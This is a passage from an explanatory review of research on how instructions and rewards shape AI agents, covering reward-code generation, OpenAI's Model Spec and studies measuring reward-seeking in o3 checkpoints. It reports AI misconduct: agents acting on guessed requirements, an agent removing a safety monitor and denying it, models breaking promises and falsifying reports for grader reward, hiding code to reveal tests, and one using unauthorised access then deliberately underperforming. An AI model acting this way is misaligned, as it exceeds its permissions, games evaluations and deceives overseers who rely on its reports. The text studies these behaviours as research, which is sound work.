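Some of these actions are harmless, such as looking around. But many agents wrote that details were missing and acted anyway. In the shop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 960 actions, and for 920 of them it wrote that the requirements were missing. According to a language model that reviewed the responses, all 920 actions depended on those requirements. In another case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that it had no stated goal, reasoned that it must have selected grey curtains for a reason, and bought them.

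GPT-5.6-Sol seems to use its surroundings in place of the task. It acted 99.7% of the time in household states where the next move looked obvious, such as standing at a closed safe with a phone in hand, but 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

Liu and colleagues suspect that training on recorded trajectories encourages this, because a model can often predict the recorded action from the situation alone. They trained seven models this way and found that the models' attention (the weight a network gives to each part of its input) generally shifted from the task description to the current observation. Attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses, so they also swapped in a different task for which the recorded action was wrong. In most settings, the models took the recorded action more often as training went on. One model correctly restated that two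 phones belonged in the safe but then put the phone in the drawer.

The proposed remedy adds a training penalty based on how much better the model predicts the recorded response when given the right task than when given a similar but wrong one. The penalty applies when this gap becomes smaller than it was at the start of training. For one model, average success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%.

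### From a sentence to reward code

A language model can translate a written request into a reward function, expressed as computer code. A separate agent can then learn from that reward without reading the request. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for long tasks made up of subtasks, such as fetching and delivering supplies one at a time.

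People who describe such tasks often care about the order of the subtasks as well as how the agent carries out each one. The method therefore produces two reward functions:

- The high-level reward depends on the previous subtask, the current state and the next subtask. It can express "deliver all supplies of one type before switching to another".
- The low-level reward depends on the state, the current subtask and the action. It can express "avoid the stool while fetching or delivering an egg".

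Like "always move in the same direction", the first instruction needs memory, which the high-level reward supplies by taking the previous subtask into account.

GPT-4o received a description of the task, parts of the simulator's code, a list of subtasks and the user's wishes, and wrote 24 candidates for each set-up. The program discarded code that didn't run or referred to variables that didn't exist. It then trained agents on the low-level rewards, kept the agents that could still complete their subtasks, and trained them to choose subtasks using the high-level rewards. Both stages added the new rewards to existing ones for completing the task.

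| Simulated task | What the user wanted | Fully as wanted, single reward | Fully as wanted, two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Finish one type of supply first; avoid danger zones while carrying | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Household | Alternate apples and eggs; keep eggs away from a stool | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | Chop ingredients in a given order | 10.0% | 92.9% |

These percentages cover only reward functions that ran and let the agent finish the task. In the first two tasks, the single reward could not express the required order, so its failure there is unsurprising. The kitchen is a fairer test, because a single reward could express the chopping order. But GPT-4o had to work out from coordinates which ingredient the agent was chopping, and only one candidate got this right. With two levels, GPT-4o could refer to the subtask "chop onion". Much of the gain therefore comes from people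 having already divided the task into named subtasks.

Thirty people recruited online also watched videos of the agents and rated them from 1 to 5. The two-level agents averaged 4.47 for chopping order, and the others averaged 1.70. The ratings were similar for avoiding danger zones, which a single reward can express.

### Where errors enter on each route

| Problem | An agent acts on the sentence | A model turns the sentence into a reward |
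|---|---|---|
| A detail is missing | The agent guesses, looks it up or asks, separately in each run | The guess becomes part of the code and affects every run |
| The model misreads the sentence | A report on the wrong subject | A wrong condition, such as penalising closeness to the stool only at the moment of picking up the egg |
| The sentence loses its influence | The agent does what the situation suggests | The new reward is too weak beside the reward for finishing the task |
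| The agent finds a loophole | It satisfies the wording but not the intention | It collects reward without doing what the user wanted |
| Someone can notice | From a question, a stated assumption or the result | By reading the code or watching the trained agent before anyone uses it |

Reward code suits a task that an agent will repeat many times, because one careful check covers all the later runs. Training an agent for a research question that somebody asks once would be wasteful, and asking the user a short question can help more. Qian and colleagues gave their model complete instructions, so their results don't show how it would handle missing details. Their automatic filters also don't test whether the agent follows the user's wishes, so they would pass an agent that delivers every egg to the sink but brushes past the stool each time.

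## OpenAI's Model Spec: general principles for agents trained on rewards

While a user's request covers one job, a company that releases a language model has to specify how the model should behave with every user, including in situations nobody has listed. OpenAI does this in the Model Spec, a public document first released in 2024 and reorganised on 29 October 2026. Its principles are very abstract, but some of the training meant to teach them uses numerical rewards.

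### Five values in place of many rules

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models now take more consequential actions and so need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version groups its guidance under five values, described in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The last column gives an example of what each value leaves open.

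| Value | What OpenAI wants from the model | Left to the model's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to human intent | Understand what matters to people and help them pursue it | How far to read beyond the words of a request |
| Harm minimisation | Respect firm safety boundaries and account for foreseeable consequences | Which consequences are foreseeable |
| Honesty and transparency | Be truthful about what it knows, does and is unsure of | Which doubts are worth mentioning |
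| Human agency | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | When helping turns into taking over |
| Care | Consider the people affected, follow relevant norms and do reliable work | Which norms are relevant |

OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main passage on it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases its users did not foresee. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. For example, the model can warn a user that they may regret sending an angry email, but it should not act on that prediction as if the user had already decided not to send it.

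In inverse reward design, the robot infers what Alice meant and acts on that inference by itself. Under the Spec, the model makes a similar inference but leaves the decision to the user.

### Hard rules and defaults

Instructions from OpenAI, developers and users can conflict, and a "chain of command" determines which of them apply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, explains how firmly each part of the text binds the model:

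- Neither developers nor users can override the hard rules. Most of these are prohibitions, such as the one against helping somebody build a bomb.
- Users can override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, but only explicitly. A user can ask for one side of an argument, but the model should not guess that they want to hear it.
- Guidelines on matters such as tone give way to context, without an explicit request.

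If a user asks the model to make fun of them, that request outranks the default against abuse.

OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. OpenAI argues that training them to obey only instructions it considers good for society would mean deciding moral questions for all their users.

Mowshowitz compared the October text with its predecessor and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Controlling side effects used to be a hard rule but is now a default that users can override. Other parts became stricter. The model must actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and must treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a test, unless somebody has explicitly told it otherwise. Mowshowitz asks why the last rule covers only side effects, since the intended effects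 of an action are just as real.

### What OpenAI removed

The October update removed most of the detailed guidance on style, because OpenAI wants style to adapt to each person's preferences. Some rules had also become unnecessary. For example, OpenAI said in March that earlier models needed to be told to show their working before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learn to do this during reinforcement learning.

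OpenAI cut back substance as well as style. The previous version had whole sections on loving humanity and being curious, which Mowshowitz would have preferred to see given more prominence. Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples because the right answer already follows from several principles. In March, OpenAI had described good examples as close to a difficult boundary. An easy example does little to define a value such as "care", because it fits almost any reading of the word.

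### From a text to a score

OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people. It does not publish its full training recipe, and it uses different methods for different kinds of behaviour. One method it names is deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written rules before it answers. In outline, a text can shape a model in five steps:

1. People write the principles and add short examples of answers that follow or violate them.
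2. A model answers many prompts with the relevant principles in front of it. A grader, usually another language model, keeps the answers that comply, and developers train the model to produce such answers without seeing the text.
3. The model attempts new tasks, and a grader that has the relevant principles scores each attempt. For code, the grader may be a set of automatic tests.
4. Reinforcement learning makes attempts with high scores more likely.
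5. Developers test the model on separate scenarios, then revise the training or the text.

Steps 3 and 4 turn the abstract specification into a reward function, and someone has to settle trade-offs the text left open. In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to free 10 GB on a shared computer. The grader gives up to 6 points for freeing space and up to 4 for avoiding harmful side effects. One run deletes a colleague's recordings and reports that it "removed unneeded files". Another clears 5 GB of temporary files and asks about the recordings.

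| What the grader sees | Run that deletes the recordings | Run that asks |
|---|---|---|
| Free space and final message | 6 + 4 = 10 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Every command as well | 6 + 0 = 6 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

The Spec's guidance on side effects, which includes minimising irreversible actions, favours the run that asks. Training with the first grader would still make the deletion more likely. Even the second grader scores the right run only one point higher, and the two runs would have tied if the space had been worth 8 points instead of 6. A hard rule that no benefit may outweigh is even more difficult to turn into a single score.

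According to Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, OpenAI trained a model on such scores, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in realistic scenarios, and the model improved on several alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, using 100 training steps with 512 answers each. The effects on other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data were not good enough to improve newer models or because those models had less room to improve.

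OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. In March, OpenAI had explained that its models' behaviour diverges from the text because training lags behind new versions, sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour and cannot cover every situation. A model can also behave correctly in training for the wrong reason, such as to please the grader.

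### Whom does the model side with?

When the grader rewards what users and developers want, a model's behaviour does not show whom it is trying to satisfy. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models false beliefs in which the preferences of the grader, users and developers conflict. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

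The researchers, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained each model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers that described the grader's and users' preferences as facts. The documents did not describe how AI models respond to these preferences, so the model had no response to imitate. Just stating the grader's preference in the prompt would not have been enough, because a capable model might not believe it or might recognise a test. One model chose the users' preference because it expected a grader to reward that choice.

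For each comparison, they trained two copies of a model. One learned, for example, that graders prefer single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. An earlier version of the test described only one party's preference and failed, because models inferred that other parties shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

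To check the method, the team trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to that model's training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

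They then tested four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that targeted only capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader more strongly when it conflicted with users, leadership or EU law, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, the gaps between the two sides changed little.

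Another test involved honesty, because quotation marks have no moral significance. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

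In each case, the model also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Its belief about what the grader rewarded multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Most of the difference comes from the copy that became honest when it believed that graders reward honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

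These results come from o3 after reinforcement learning but before any safety training, so they don't measure how often the released model behaves this way. They also show that a good score on an honesty test is weak evidence that a model is honest, because the late checkpoint would have looked honest to anyone who tested it while it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

### Cheating and wanting a high score

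Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Meinke, a researcher on the o3 study, uses four cases to distinguish them.

| | Behaves as intended | Gets a high reward in an unintended way |
|---|---|---|
| Does not reason about reward | Solves a coding task as asked | The boat that circles to hit the same targets |
| Reasons about reward | Does not fake test results, because a grader might notice | Fakes them, because it expects a higher score |

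A count of cheating covers only the right-hand column, but such counts are still worrying. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in which the evaluation organisation METR detected the highest rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with the same software. The model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face.

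The bottom-left case is harder to detect, because the behaviour is correct and the model may not write down its reasons. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score might have looked suspicious.

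The two tendencies can also occur together. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap rose less for another open model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15, so the strength of the connection varies a lot between models.

### Why varied training might make it worse

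Developers usually respond to a bad habit by training on more varied tasks, so that a trick that works on one kind of task fails on others. But working out what the grader rewards helps on almost every task. If 10,000 training runs are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a habit that suits only one kind can earn rewards in 100 runs, while working out what the grader rewards can earn them in all 10,000.

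*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a simple mathematical model in which reasoning about reward dominates after training, even if it is very rare at first, as long as the tasks are varied enough. This is still a hypothesis about real models, and the evidence so far is mixed. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the contrastive test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, or the effect may depend on something specific to o3.

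Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for investigating such differences by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers could use these measurements to try to change the pressure that produces reward-seeking, instead of penalising each bad action afterwards.

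### Rules or judgment

In March, OpenAI rejected the idea that a company could replace the whole Spec with "be helpful and safe" if models are becoming better at judgment. Intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but it does not determine how to weigh one person's freedom against another's safety. With such a short instruction, the model would make these choices itself, and people would have no text to criticise or amend. A detailed text also helps users tell a fault from intended behaviour and lets two readers check whether an answer complies.

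The argument for relying on judgment is that no list of rules covers every case. OpenAI accepts this too, and compares the Spec to a written constitution that needs courts to interpret it. A rule can also give a bad result in a case its writers never considered, as Alice's reward function did when her robot reached the lava.

Companies have struck this balance differently. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue, according to Mowshowitz. The Model Spec still consists of principles and rules of action, and the October update may have widened the difference. A good character can guide a model through situations that no rule covers, but it is harder for outsiders to check whether a model acted with good character than whether it revealed private data.

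Reward-seeking complicates the use of both precise rules and broad values. A precise rule makes the grader more reliable, but a reward-seeking model follows the rule only where it expects the grader to enforce it. Training on a broad value such as care gives the model no better reason to behave well unobserved if it learned only to predict which answers a grader would call caring. Higher scores after training on beneficial traits could therefore mean either that the model acquired those traits or that it learned to predict the grader. Developers could run the contrastive test on those models to see whether they stay truthful when they believe the grader rewards something else.
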